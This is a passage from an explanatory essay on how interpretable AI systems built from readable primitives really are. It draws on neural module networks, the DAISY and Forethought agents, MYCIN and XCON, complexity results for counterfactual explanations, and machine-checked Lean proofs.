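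Tests for natural units also depend on a choice of level. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, want each feature to match exactly one concept. A dictionary with too few features misses concepts or mixes them together, and one with too many contains duplicates or features that never become active. But whether a dictionary has too few or too many features depends on how finely someone chooses to divide the concepts, and Zhang and Wang accept that evidence about a feature's meaning depends on that choice too. They also found that the features that contribute most to the network's activity tend to be the hardest to interpret. A developer who checks a library should therefore start with the primitives that programs use most, instead of averaging over all of them.

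In practice, it is best to keep primitives at more than one level. Some newer autoencoders do this by learning broad and narrow features together. In *Tree SAE* (2026), a dictionary organised as a tree had less feature splitting than an earlier layered design when both dictionaries were small, and about as much when they were large. Program libraries can also have layers. In DreamCoder's sorting program, each learned primitive is a short program made from lower-level ones.

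With a layered library, a system can begin its explanation at the level that suits most users and let them open any step. A user who asks about the largest city in France sees five lines. A developer worried about missing populations opens only SortDescending and sees three more, one for each pair of cities it compared. She reads eight lines instead of 44 and still reaches the decision she wants to check. What counts as a primitive then depends on where each reader stops, but every step a reader might want to open must contain readable steps.

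## What if a primitive is itself a black box?

A layered library lets readers open a step to see the simpler steps inside it, but some steps can't be broken down into steps that people can read. For example, nobody knows how to write simple rules that find the dogs in a photograph, so a system has to use a neural network for this step. Its explanation can still include the line "I found the dogs", but "find the dogs" is only the name a developer gave the network, which may have learned to do something else. If it has, people can read the program, but it isn't a faithful explanation of what the system did.

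### Modules that don't match their names

Researchers ran into this problem with *neural module networks*, which date from 2016. These systems turn a question into a readable program whose primitives, called modules, are neural networks. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a photograph, the program finds the dogs and counts them, keeps the black ones and counts those, then compares the two counts.

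Developers typically trained all the modules together, using only the final answers. If the answer was right, the training rewarded the "find" module whether or not it had found the right objects. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two dogs, one of which isn't black. The network correctly rejected a sentence about them, but its "find" module had missed one of the dogs because it had merged finding with filtering by colour.

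To measure how well the modules did their own jobs, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should have picked out in 536 examples. The researchers gave the network the correct program every time, so any mistake had to come from the modules. This applies the prediction test to learned steps. The F1 scores below compare the modules' choices with the experts' boxes:

| Version of the network | F1 |
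|---|---|
| Counting module can see the picture | 0.11 |
| Counting module sees only the boxes that earlier modules chose | 0.28 |
| The same, and modules see only their own words | 0.33 |
| The same as the 0.28 version, with "find" and "filter" trained on labelled objects first | 0.36 |
| All of these changes | 0.47 |
| Highest score possible with the available boxes | 0.89 |

In the worst version, the counting module could do the finding itself, so training did little to make the "find" module learn its task. The "find" module also received too much information, because each word came mixed with information about the rest of the sentence. In one example, it apparently looked for *eating* llamas instead of llamas. None of the llamas were eating, so it selected none. It found them once the researchers hid the other words.

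Together, the changes lowered accuracy on the final answers only slightly, from 71.2% to 68.7%. But even the best version reached only about half of the possible score, and the results depended heavily on the argument given to the module. The "find" module scored 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins, which are much rarer in the data. A developer who has tested a learned primitive on dogs therefore knows little about how it handles safety pins, even though the two explanations differ by only a noun.

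Subramanian and colleagues also tested a network that answers questions about paragraphs of text. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, the program finds all the touchdowns and then takes the maximum. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, "find" had to pick out the longest touchdown by itself, and the modules' error score rose from 6.5 to 8.4. If a library of learned modules lacks a primitive, the other modules may take over its work, and their names stop being accurate, whereas a missing primitive in a library of ordinary code makes programs longer.

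Adding a module that was too high-level also made the other modules worse. The module, "extract-answer", goes straight from the text to the answer. It raised the network's score from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised the error score of the other modules from 6.9 to 9.5, partly because they got less training.

Faithful modules sometimes helped the network with new kinds of question. After training on questions about maximums, the text network scored 78.3 on questions about minimums if its modules had also received direct training in their own jobs, and 32.3 if they hadn't. But on pictures, the least faithful network tended to do best on new programs. Developers therefore can't use accuracy to tell whether each module does the job it is named for.

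Gauderis and colleagues later set a stricter standard, judging an explanation by how well it accounts for a model's intermediate results at every layer. An explanation that gives the right answer but identifies the wrong dogs would fail. Some newer systems also train and test learned primitives separately before combining them.

### DAISY and the Indian restaurant

DAISY's primitives are ordinary code, so "find" does what its name says. But in its tests, a neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, first matched each request to one that DAISY had learned. One user's request was "I would like to go to an Indian restaurant in the North". DAISY had not learned to search by cuisine and area, so the encoder chose the closest request it had, one for information on a restaurant with a particular name. That request required a name, and the system matched the word "restaurant" to Restaurant Alimentum.

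Wahde and Virgolin report DAISY's reply: "It is a moderate price restaurant offering modern European cuisine". The expected reply was that two restaurants matched.

If the user had asked for an explanation, it would have been roughly, "I retrieved the item named Restaurant Alimentum, then read off its price range and cuisine." This is true, since DAISY did retrieve that item and the values came from the database. But it doesn't explain how a request for Indian food became a request for Restaurant Alimentum.

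This explanation would help the user notice the misunderstanding, since she never mentioned Alimentum, though "modern European" already reveals the mistake. But if she had asked for a moderately priced restaurant in the North and the encoder had made the same match, the reply would look like a sensible recommendation, and she would have no reason to ask for an explanation. If she did ask, she would find the mistake only by noticing that none of the steps checked the area.

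The 2021 proposal allowed black boxes to process language but not to make decisions. The encoder complied with that rule, but it also selected which program to run and which restaurant to look up, leaving DAISY no further decisions. When a system's programs are fixed, interpreting the request may be the most important decision.

Wahde and Virgolin partly anticipated this. They write that if a black box may influence decisions, researchers should look for ways to identify and reduce the risks. They also write that the agent should tell the user when a match is imperfect, which the version of DAISY in the tests didn't do. A question such as "Do you want information about Restaurant Alimentum?" would have prevented the error.

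The 2023 paper suggests two remedies. DAISY could ask for confirmation whenever the match scores too low, although someone would have to choose the threshold, and a wrong match with a high score would still get through. Or a neural network could suggest other wordings while someone teaches DAISY, and that person could accept or reject each one. The second remedy is safer because a person checks the network's suggestions before any customer depends on them, but DAISY would still not recognize wordings that nobody had approved.

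### Primitives written in plain language

Many tasks also need judgements about language in the middle of the program. A system that solves murder mysteries has to decide whether a suspect's alibi holds, and no sorting or filtering operation can do that. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses *pseudo-tools* for such steps. A pseudo-tool has a name, fixed input and output types, and a plain-language description of its job. From the outside it resembles an ordinary function, but a language model carries it out.

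A pseudo-tool for alibis might take the story and a suspect's name and return "yes" or "no". The model that runs it receives only these inputs, not the rest of the system's reasoning. This restriction resembles the change that helped the "find" module with the llamas, and it also lets a developer test the step by itself. But she still can't see how the model reached its answer, and the pseudo-tool's description is an instruction to the model rather than a record of what it did.

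People can write pseudo-tools by hand, or a program can extract them from records of an agent's work. Kumar and colleagues do this in four stages:

1. A language model gives each thought in the records a short label, such as "verify suspect alibi".
2. It merges labels that mean the same thing.
3. The program keeps the most common labels, up to a limit of five in these experiments.
4. A language model writes a name, input and output types, and a description for each one.

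The researchers then gave the same agent either the handmade steps or the five learned pseudo-tools. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved:

| Task | Handmade | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 57.0 | 75.0 |
| Tracking where objects are | 30.2 | 68.9 |
| Assigning people to teams | 44.0 | 68.0 |
| Planning meetings | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Planning trips | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Applying basketball transfer rules | 65.2 | 71.7 |
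| Medical calculations | 44.0 | 54.0 |

Five learned primitives per task usually worked better than the handmade ones when an agent chose its own steps as it went along. This comparison favors the learned primitives, because the handmade ones worked better in the fixed programs they were designed for than they did with the agent. Across a similar set of eight tasks, those fixed programs averaged 55%, about the same as the agent with learned primitives.

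These scores also measure only the final answers, so they don't show whether the step "verify suspect alibi" verifies alibis. A separate experiment on medical calculations suggests that learned steps can be more accurate but less informative than handmade ones. The handmade steps were to identify the right calculator, extract the patient's values and compute the result. The learned ones were "calculate clinical score", "compute clinical value" and "apply clinical score". Accuracy rose from 58.2% with the handmade steps to 66.4% with the learned ones, but the learned names fail the exposure test because each one covers the whole calculation. A doctor who suspects the system used the wrong formula would rather read the handmade steps.

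*ChainRec* (2026) extracts primitives in a similar way for a system that recommends products. It collects a strong model's reasoning, keeps chains that are correct and short, groups similar steps, and turns each group into a named tool. The 37 primitives in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* also come from groups of steps, but some are based on 195 segments of the records and others on just one. Each primitive has a small program that checks its output and a fallback answer to use if the check fails.

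Replacing the black box with code would be better still. Kumar and colleagues asked a coding model to write ordinary Python functions that reproduce a pseudo-tool's recorded outputs. They kept a function only if it rarely gave wrong answers on new examples. The functions could hand difficult cases back to the language model. This worked for 12 pseudo-tools across 7 of the 13 benchmarks they tried. But *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) reports that rewriting all of an agent's learned procedures as Python lowered accuracy in nine out of ten combinations of model and task. Code suits steps that have an exact procedure, and judging an alibi probably doesn't have one.

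Readable code can also make an explanation worse by replacing the named steps that the designer chose for it. On three tasks, Kumar and colleagues' learning methods wrote Python programs that didn't use the pseudo-tools at all. Most of these programs worked well on new problems, and a programmer could in principle read every line, though some were hundreds of steps long.

### A language model for every tool

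A related approach attaches a language model to each ordinary tool. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the combination an *agent-native primitive* in *The Last Mile to the Real World*. Each primitive consists of a resource, such as a piece of code or a booking service, and a "resident" language model that applies the resource to requests in plain language. Primitives can also send messages to each other. The same model can serve every primitive, reading a different resource each time.

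*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) describes a library of this kind with 25,519 tools. That number has little to do with how many kinds of operation an agent needs, because each primitive wraps one existing tool, and thousands of those tools are separate online services.

Agent-native primitives make agents more capable. On 46 practical tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 9 with its usual software and 39 with the primitives. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 9 and 35.

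The results for transparency are mixed. The tool may be predictable, but a language model chooses its input. A booking service can work correctly and still book the wrong flight if it receives the wrong date, just as DAISY correctly looked up the wrong restaurant. Many of these primitives come with their own checks, such as tests for a piece of code. Jin and colleagues point out that passing these checks shows only that the primitive's own step succeeded, not that the result serves the task. They therefore also check the combined result, and they don't let any language model overrule a failed test. Where an exact procedure exists, they use code instead of the resident model.

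### One run of Forethought

Forethought, the system that builds agents from a library of primitives, explicitly separates code from black boxes. Its *symbolic* primitives are ordinary code, and the others are small language models, each trained for one narrow job. Every primitive has a *contract*, a condition on its output that the system checks during the run. A contract might require a list in a certain format, or that any extracted name appear in the original text.

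Bhat and colleagues work through a request to an airline: "Correct passenger name on reservation G2LTC4 to James Nguyen." The passenger's name in the booking is Ethan Nguyen.

1. *Split the request.* A small model produces two tasks: retrieve the reservation, then update the name. The contract requires that each task matches an available function and that the tasks together cover the request.
2. *Set up a scratchpad.* Code creates a store for facts that later steps will need.
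3. *Order the tasks.* A small model determines which tasks depend on others. Code checks that they don't depend on each other in a circle, then sorts them. The retrieval comes first.
4. *Check the prerequisites.* The update needs the reservation and the passenger's date of birth. Code finds both in the scratchpad, where the retrieval put them.
5. *Choose a function and fill in its arguments.* A small model picks the function that updates passengers. Code takes "James" and "Nguyen" from the request and the date of birth, 2 August 1998, from the scratchpad. It calls the function only when no argument is missing.

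The trace records each primitive's inputs, outputs and contract checks, and which model ran it. A developer can see, for example, that the date of birth came from the booking and not from a model's guess.

If an output breaks its contract, the program can try again with different inputs, switch to an alternative or stop with an error report. In the first step, for instance, this would happen if the task matched no available function. The language for combining primitives allows sequences, parallel steps, branches, repetition and fallbacks, but a Forethought program always stops because every repetition has a limit and every list of alternatives is finite.

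Serious mistakes are still possible with the contracts. Suppose the airline also has a function for cancelling reservations, which needs only the reservation number, the same input needed to retrieve a reservation. If the small model picked the cancellation function instead of the retrieval function in the first task, a contract that checks only the types of the arguments would allow the cancellation.

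Stricter contracts would catch more mistakes but also reject good answers. The rule that an extracted name must appear in the text would have stopped DAISY's encoder from extracting "Alimentum", which the user never wrote. But if the rule applied to every detail, it would also stop the encoder from matching "inexpensive" to "cheap", the kind of matching DAISY needed an encoder for.

### How much the contracts help

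Bhat and colleagues tested Forethought on four benchmarks in which agents use software tools over several turns. τ²-Bench covers customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The others are two versions of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and LiveMCPBench, which has a large collection of tools. In each test, Forethought's primitives produced a trace, and a larger language model used it to write the final response. The table compares average scores for these larger models with and without Forethought:

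| Larger model | Alone | With Forethought | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.9 | 72.9 | 109% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51.2 | 72.7 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.7 | 72.4 | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 28% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 6% |

The median gain is 32%. All five models end up within five points of each other, probably because they all rely heavily on the same small models. The larger models didn't have this help when working alone, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of readable steps.

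Another experiment comes closer. Bhat and colleagues kept the primitives but removed the contracts, the prerequisite checks and the recovery from errors. Each primitive simply used whatever the previous one produced. These averages cover the airline, the shop and the newer version of BFCL:

| Larger model | Alone | Primitives without checks | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.3 | 39.1 | 77.7 |
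| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 82.4 |

GPT-OSS-120B did worse with unchecked primitives than with none, since a mistake in one step could spoil the later ones. Most of the drop came from BFCL, where the score fell from 61 to 14. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with unchecked primitives than with none. So dividing a task into named steps doesn't reliably improve a system, and most of the benefit came from the checks. The experiment can't show which checks mattered, because the researchers removed them all at once.

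Bhat and colleagues ran most configurations only once. They treat differences of about a point as noise, so Forethought's best average of 76.8 effectively ties with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, at 76.7. A drop of 38.6 points is much harder to explain by chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Guaranteed, measured and unknown

Code can enforce some properties of every Forethought run, but the only evidence that the small models judge correctly comes from tests. Bhat and colleagues tested each model separately on artificial examples and counted an answer as right only if it matched the target exactly. Training raised average accuracy from 76.4% to 92.5%.

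| Question about a run | What developers know |
|---|---|
| Will the program stop? | guaranteed |
| Does every function call have all its required arguments? | guaranteed |
| Did the model split the request correctly? | 92.8% in tests |
| Did it propose the right step for an unmet prerequisite? | 87.4% in tests |
| Did it choose the right function? | 96.9% in tests |
| How often does a wrong output pass its contract? | unknown |
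| Does the final response follow the trace? | unknown |

The percentages may be lower in practice, because the test examples came from the same set of scenarios as the training examples, and the researchers haven't yet tried the system with unfamiliar sets of tools. The last row matters for anyone who reads the trace as an explanation, because the larger model can ignore parts of the trace when it writes its response, and no contract checks that response. The trace faithfully records what the primitives did, but it may not explain why the customer got a particular answer.

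An explanation could mark these differences line by line. "I took the date of birth from the booking" needs no qualification, because code did it and the trace records the source. "I chose the function that updates passengers" should come with a note that a language model made the choice, and that the model chose correctly in about 97% of tests.

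## What happens to transparency when many primitives are combined?

A system can be hard to understand even if every step is clear and correct. Wahde and Virgolin hoped to prevent this by making the primitives high-level enough, but in 2024 Wahde conceded that a system of easily interpretable components may become much less interpretable as a whole if it has many components or if many variables affect its decisions. This is one of his reasons for wanting systems to explain their decisions in words, though each explanation covers only one run.

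### One run and all runs

Suppose a restaurant assistant asks 20 yes-or-no questions before it recommends a dish, such as whether the guest eats meat and whether she is in a hurry. After each answer, it takes one of two steps. The trace of one run contains 20 answers and 20 steps, which a person can read in a minute. But the program has up to 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 paths. A developer who read one trace a minute without stopping would need about two years to read them all.

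The number of paths also depends on how the branches connect. If the assistant stopped at the first "no", the same 20 questions would create only 21 paths. In the longer version, the paths multiply because they rejoin after every question, so each question can follow any combination of earlier answers.

Even a million paths are manageable if the branches are independent, meaning that what happens at one never affects what happens at another. The developer can then check the two sides of each branch separately. Her work grows quickly if the branches interact:

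| Branches that can affect each other | Combinations to check |
|---|---|
| none | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| any two | 190 pairs × 4 = 760 |
| any three | 1,140 triples × 8 = 9,120 |
| all 20 | 1,048,576 |

### Steps that affect each other

Steps often interact through shared memory. In DAISY, for example, every step can use what earlier steps left in working memory. Suppose that a restaurant serves an omelette, a lentil curry and a steak, and that its dish of the day is fish soup. Its assistant has two rules:

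- If the guest is vegetarian, remove the dishes with meat or fish.
- If the list has fewer than three dishes, add the dish of the day.

Both rules are sensible, but for a vegetarian guest the result depends on their order:

| Order | List after one rule | List after both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Remove, then add | omelette, lentil curry | omelette, lentil curry, fish soup |
| Add, then remove | omelette, lentil curry, steak | omelette, lentil curry |

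If the assistant applies the two rules in the first order, it offers fish soup to a vegetarian. Each line of its explanation would be true, and a developer who read either rule alone would find nothing wrong. The number of possible orders grows from two with two rules to 3,628,800 with ten.

Steps that sometimes fail cause a different problem. If *n* steps are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, then all of them are right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>:

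| Steps | Each right 99% of the time | Each right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Real errors are seldom independent. If each of 100 steps fails 1% of the time, the share of runs without errors can range from 99%, when all the steps fail on the same unusual requests, to zero, when no two steps ever fail in the same run. Some errors don't change the answer, and contracts can catch others. The calculation applies mainly to steps that need judgement, such as those a language model carries out, because ordinary code, such as a sorting step, doesn't fail at random.

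### What MYCIN's rules left out

Developers of *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, met these problems decades ago. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. Doctors could answer any of its questions with "WHY". Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types "WHY" three times. MYCIN replies first that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, then that this will show whether he has received steroids, and finally that the steroids are relevant to which organisms are causing the infection. Each reply includes the rule it is trying to apply.

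These explanations described MYCIN's reasoning accurately, so Clancey expected them to be useful for teaching. But when he worked on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he was surprised by how little the explanations could help students.

One reason was that the rules lacked justifications. A simple rule prevented MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it omitted the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Even people on the project found this confusing. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he joined in January 1975 and by April had written an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?"

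The conditions in a rule also served different purposes, but they all looked alike. One rule concluded that certain bacteria might be causing an infection if five conditions held:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

Only the last condition is the evidence the rule is about. The first three set the context, and the fourth stops MYCIN from asking whether a child drinks alcohol. A student could easily misread the fourth as meaning that the bacteria affect adults differently.

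The order of the questions was confusing too. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order in which people had entered them, so it asked about alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543). But the order of the conditions inside a rule could be deliberate. Together, these conditions made MYCIN decide whether the patient had meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, then which bacteria to treat. MYCIN couldn't explain which parts of the question order were a medical plan and which were accidental. According to Clancey, people had to work out the program's strategy by drawing diagrams of the rules.

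MYCIN performed well without this knowledge, but people need it for unusual cases. A doctor who knows why the tetracycline rule exists can break it if the infection might kill the child. Clancey also describes a kind of meningitis that unexpectedly appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area. Freak winds had carried the organisms from the San Joaquin Valley, so patients caught the disease without travelling to the valley. A specialist who understands how the disease spreads can explain these cases, but MYCIN's rules couldn't.

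Developers also need the missing knowledge when they change the rules. Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, and spent many hours with the original authors finding out what the rules were for. They found that "significant" had come to mean both that there was evidence of an infection and that a laboratory culture was free of contamination. This didn't make MYCIN's answers worse, but it made the rules that used the term harder to understand and change.

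Adding a justification to every rule would help only up to a point. Doctors often struggled to justify rules they believed, and fully explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Looking back in 1993, Clancey called such justifications design rationales, written after the fact, that help people later interpret and improve a rule. He no longer regarded them as objective proof that the rule is correct.

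### Changing half the rules every year

XCON, another expert system, worked out configurations for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that in seven years it grew to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 12 per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor. According to Wright (1993), the most serious drawback of the approach is the effort of keeping the rules up to date, consistent and valid.

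XCON's 6,200 rules form more than 19 million pairs. The rules in most pairs probably had nothing to do with each other, but anyone changing a rule had to know which others it affected. Size was only part of the trouble. DEC's products kept changing, so any program that described them would have needed frequent updates.

A small library of primitives wouldn't prevent this. The rules of MYCIN and XCON correspond to programs rather than to individual primitives, and developers can write thousands of programs with DAISY's 15 primitives.

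### Asking what would have changed the answer

Users often want to know what would have led to a different answer. That involves runs that never happened, so a computer may have to search through many possible inputs to find out. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyses how difficult this search is for different kinds of model. In its example, a journal's automatic system rejects a paper, and the author asks why. The author could be told that the system would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas.

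They call this question *minimum change required* and define it for models whose inputs are lists of yes-or-no features and whose output is also yes or no. Given a model *M*, an input *x* and a whole number *k*, is there an input *y* such that

*d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *k* and *M*(*x*) ≠ *M*(*y*)?

Here *d*(*x*, *y*) is the number of features in which the two inputs differ. If *k* = 3, for instance, the question is whether changing three or fewer features could have reversed the decision.

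A computer can answer this question quickly for a decision tree. It checks every endpoint with the opposite decision, counts how many features would have to change to get there, and keeps the smallest number. For a linear model, it changes the most influential features first. For neural networks, the question is *NP-complete*, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can answer it quickly for every large network.

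The best kind of model depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also consider *sufficient reasons*, sets of features that guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. For example, if a system rejects every paper that has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, those two features together are a sufficient reason for rejection.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
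|---|---|---|---|
| Could *k* changes reverse the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| Could *k* features guarantee the decision? | hard | easy | even harder |
| If some features are fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | easy | hard | hard |

"Easy" here means that computing time grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method achieves this in every case.

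### Simple models that are hard to explain together

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study the same questions for *ensembles*, groups of models that vote on each decision. They prove that the minimum change required is hard to compute for an ensemble of just two linear models, although it is easy to compute for either model alone.

A restaurant order illustrates why. Suppose one linear model accepts orders of at least €50, another accepts orders of at most €50, and the system accepts an order only if both do. Each model is easy to understand, but together they accept only orders that come to exactly €50. The dishes cost €7, €12, €18, €23 and €31. A guest who hasn't ordered anything asks for the smallest change that would make the system accept her order. The only answer is to order the dishes for €7, €12 and €31.

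To find it, the computer has to pick numbers that add up to a given total. This is the *subset-sum problem*, an NP-complete problem that Bassan and colleagues also use in their proof. Five dishes have only 32 combinations, but 60 dishes have more than 10<sup>18</sup>. With ordinary prices, a computer can avoid checking every combination by keeping a list of the totals it can reach. The hard cases have many features whose weights have very many digits.

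Ensembles of decision trees are easier to explain if they contain only a few trees. Every input ends at one endpoint in each tree, so *k* trees with *m* endpoints each have at most *m*<sup>*k*</sup> combinations of endpoints. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have up to a million combinations, which a computer can check easily. A hundred trees with three endpoints each have the same total of 300 endpoints, but up to about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> combinations.

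Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. They also prove that ensembles remain hard to explain even if every model is tiny, because the difficulty comes from combining the models. Breaking a system into ever smaller parts can make each part easier to read but questions about the whole system harder to answer.

These theorems have limits as guides to transparency. They concern how long a computer needs to find an explanation, not whether a person can understand it. A decision tree with 100,000 endpoints counts as easy, though no person could understand the whole tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. The theorems also describe worst cases, and modern solvers can often handle typical ones. Nor do the theorems imply that a trace is hard to produce, since a system can always record what it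 did.

They matter when a user is entitled to know what she should have done differently. Programs made of primitives don't usually vote, but a loan program that requires an applicant to pass two weighted scores has the same structure as the restaurant's two models. It could list its steps for every applicant and still be unable to work out, in reasonable time, the smallest change that would have gotten her approved.

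### Proofs that a machine can check

Computer-checked proofs are an extreme case of combining many simple steps. In Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against a small set of logical rules.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest such proof so far. The theorem concerns finite groups, which are collections of symmetries such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups consist of simple groups, much as molecules consist of atoms, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours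 every working day, would take six years.

The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations that its team had to resolve. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they took a different route to avoid a problem in one published argument.

The length of the proof doesn't make the result less certain, because each valid step derives a true statement from earlier true ones. The 37% calculation doesn't apply, because the kernel doesn't let 1% of invalid steps through. People still have to trust the kernel and check that the theorem and its definitions mean what mathematicians intend, but these are far shorter than the proof.

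Most programs built from primitives lack this advantage, because nobody has stated exactly what a correct answer is. In the 2021 program for the second largest city in France, every step worked but the answer was wrong. If developers can specify a condition that a correct answer must meet, a machine can check long programs that nobody has time to read.

But a checked proof doesn't necessarily help anyone understand why the theorem is true. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying an important proof, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that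 AI companies will produce results faster than people can absorb them.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics is understanding, but points out that the human proof of the classification was already too long for any one mathematician to absorb fully. He expects that "a village of mathematicians" may have to interpret what AI systems produce, as already happens with human proofs. Mathematicians can divide up this work and take years over it, but someone who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan can't.

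### Opening steps on demand

In principle, named sub-procedures that readers can open, like those in a layered library, work even for very large systems. Cureton and colleagues' proof has 2.05 million declarations (definitions and proved statements), organised around 100 milestones on a browsable map. If every heading contained ten others, seven levels could hold all the declarations, and a reader could reach any of them by looking at 70 headings.

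Grouping steps can also reduce the work of checking a program. Suppose the developer divides the restaurant assistant's 20 questions into four sub-procedures of five each, such as one that decides whether a dish is safe for the guest. Each sub-procedure returns yes or no. She then has to check 4 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 128 paths inside the sub-procedures and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations of their results, or 144 cases instead of more than a million.

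The saving depends on the sub-procedures affecting each other only through their results. If one also changes a shared list of dishes, the other three may behave differently, and the developer has to consider the paths in combination again, even if the sub-procedures are well named.

The reader also has to know which step to inspect. Wahde imagines a developer testing a self-driving vehicle in a simulator when it drives past a stop sign with a sticker on it. When she points out the mistake, the vehicle replies that it didn't see a stop sign. She asks how it interpreted the last road sign, and it says it read a speed limit of 50 km/h. That one question was enough to trace the mistake to the image-recognition component, but she knew what to ask because she could see the sign. A passenger who had been looking at her phone wouldn't know that anything was wrong with that step.

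Readers sometimes need a more general explanation rather than a more detailed one. In one of MYCIN's rules, a low white blood cell count suggests certain bacteria. Clancey explains this rule through more general ideas rather than chemical steps: a low count is a sign of a weakened immune system, and people with weak defences can fall ill from bacteria that normally live in the body. He argues that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already know. A useful hierarchy should therefore let readers move up to the purpose of a step as well as down to its parts.

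Developers can sometimes borrow a structure that people already know. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of 16 million lines based on a reference work of about 7,500 pages that mathematicians already use. Permanent tags link every Lean declaration to this work, so mathematicians can look up the human version of a statement. A new AI system may have no such text to link to.

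Some systems don't divide neatly into levels. A Chinese news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), describes another project that is translating parts of the classification into Lean. The proof of one theorem is a network of 30,298 statements with 186,187 dependencies, about six per statement, and the longest chain has 458 levels. Readers who recognise a statement early in the chain can stop there, but others may have to work through hundreds of steps.

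Summaries can also hide the step that matters. Wahde's proposed summary of a loop, "I iterated action A ten times", is clear, but it would still be true if the seventh repetition had used the wrong data. A system could mention any repetition that differed from the rest, but someone would have to decide in advance which differences to include.

Some mistakes arise only when steps are combined. A developer could inspect the two rules that led to a vegetarian being offered fish soup and find that both work as intended. To catch the mistake, she has to check the final list, for example by testing that no vegetarian guest receives a dish with meat or fish.

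## Can developers and lay users use the explanations?

Nobody corrected a mistake in the readable steps of Wahde and Virgolin's 2021 paper before publication, although the paper recommends such steps because people can check them. The program meant to find France's second largest city sorts in ascending order, so it returns the second smallest. The sample explanation and the teaching dialogue repeat the mistake, which was already in all three places in the August 2021 preprint. In the example Wahde printed in 2024, DAISY sorts in descending order.

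Running the program might not have exposed the mistake either. The six-item database in the earlier example has only three French cities, so the second smallest is also the second largest. The answer goes wrong only when someone adds a fourth city, such as Nice:

| French cities, in ascending order | Program's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, Marseille, Paris | Marseille | Marseille |
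| Nice, Lyon, Marseille, Paris | Lyon | Marseille |

The same steps are correct when a bus passenger asks for the second stop from here, because the nearest stop should then come first. So a reader who understands every step can still miss the mistake if she doesn't compare the steps with the question.

As of 2023, DAISY's developers had not tested how it affects users, but they suggested surveying people from different fields, using measures such as a standard usability questionnaire. For now, the best evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of explanation.

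### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how long people take to use different kinds of explanations. They told participants that a computer had learned which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation was a set of rules, such as one that gave the foods an alien wants when it is sunny and the alien is calm or nodding.

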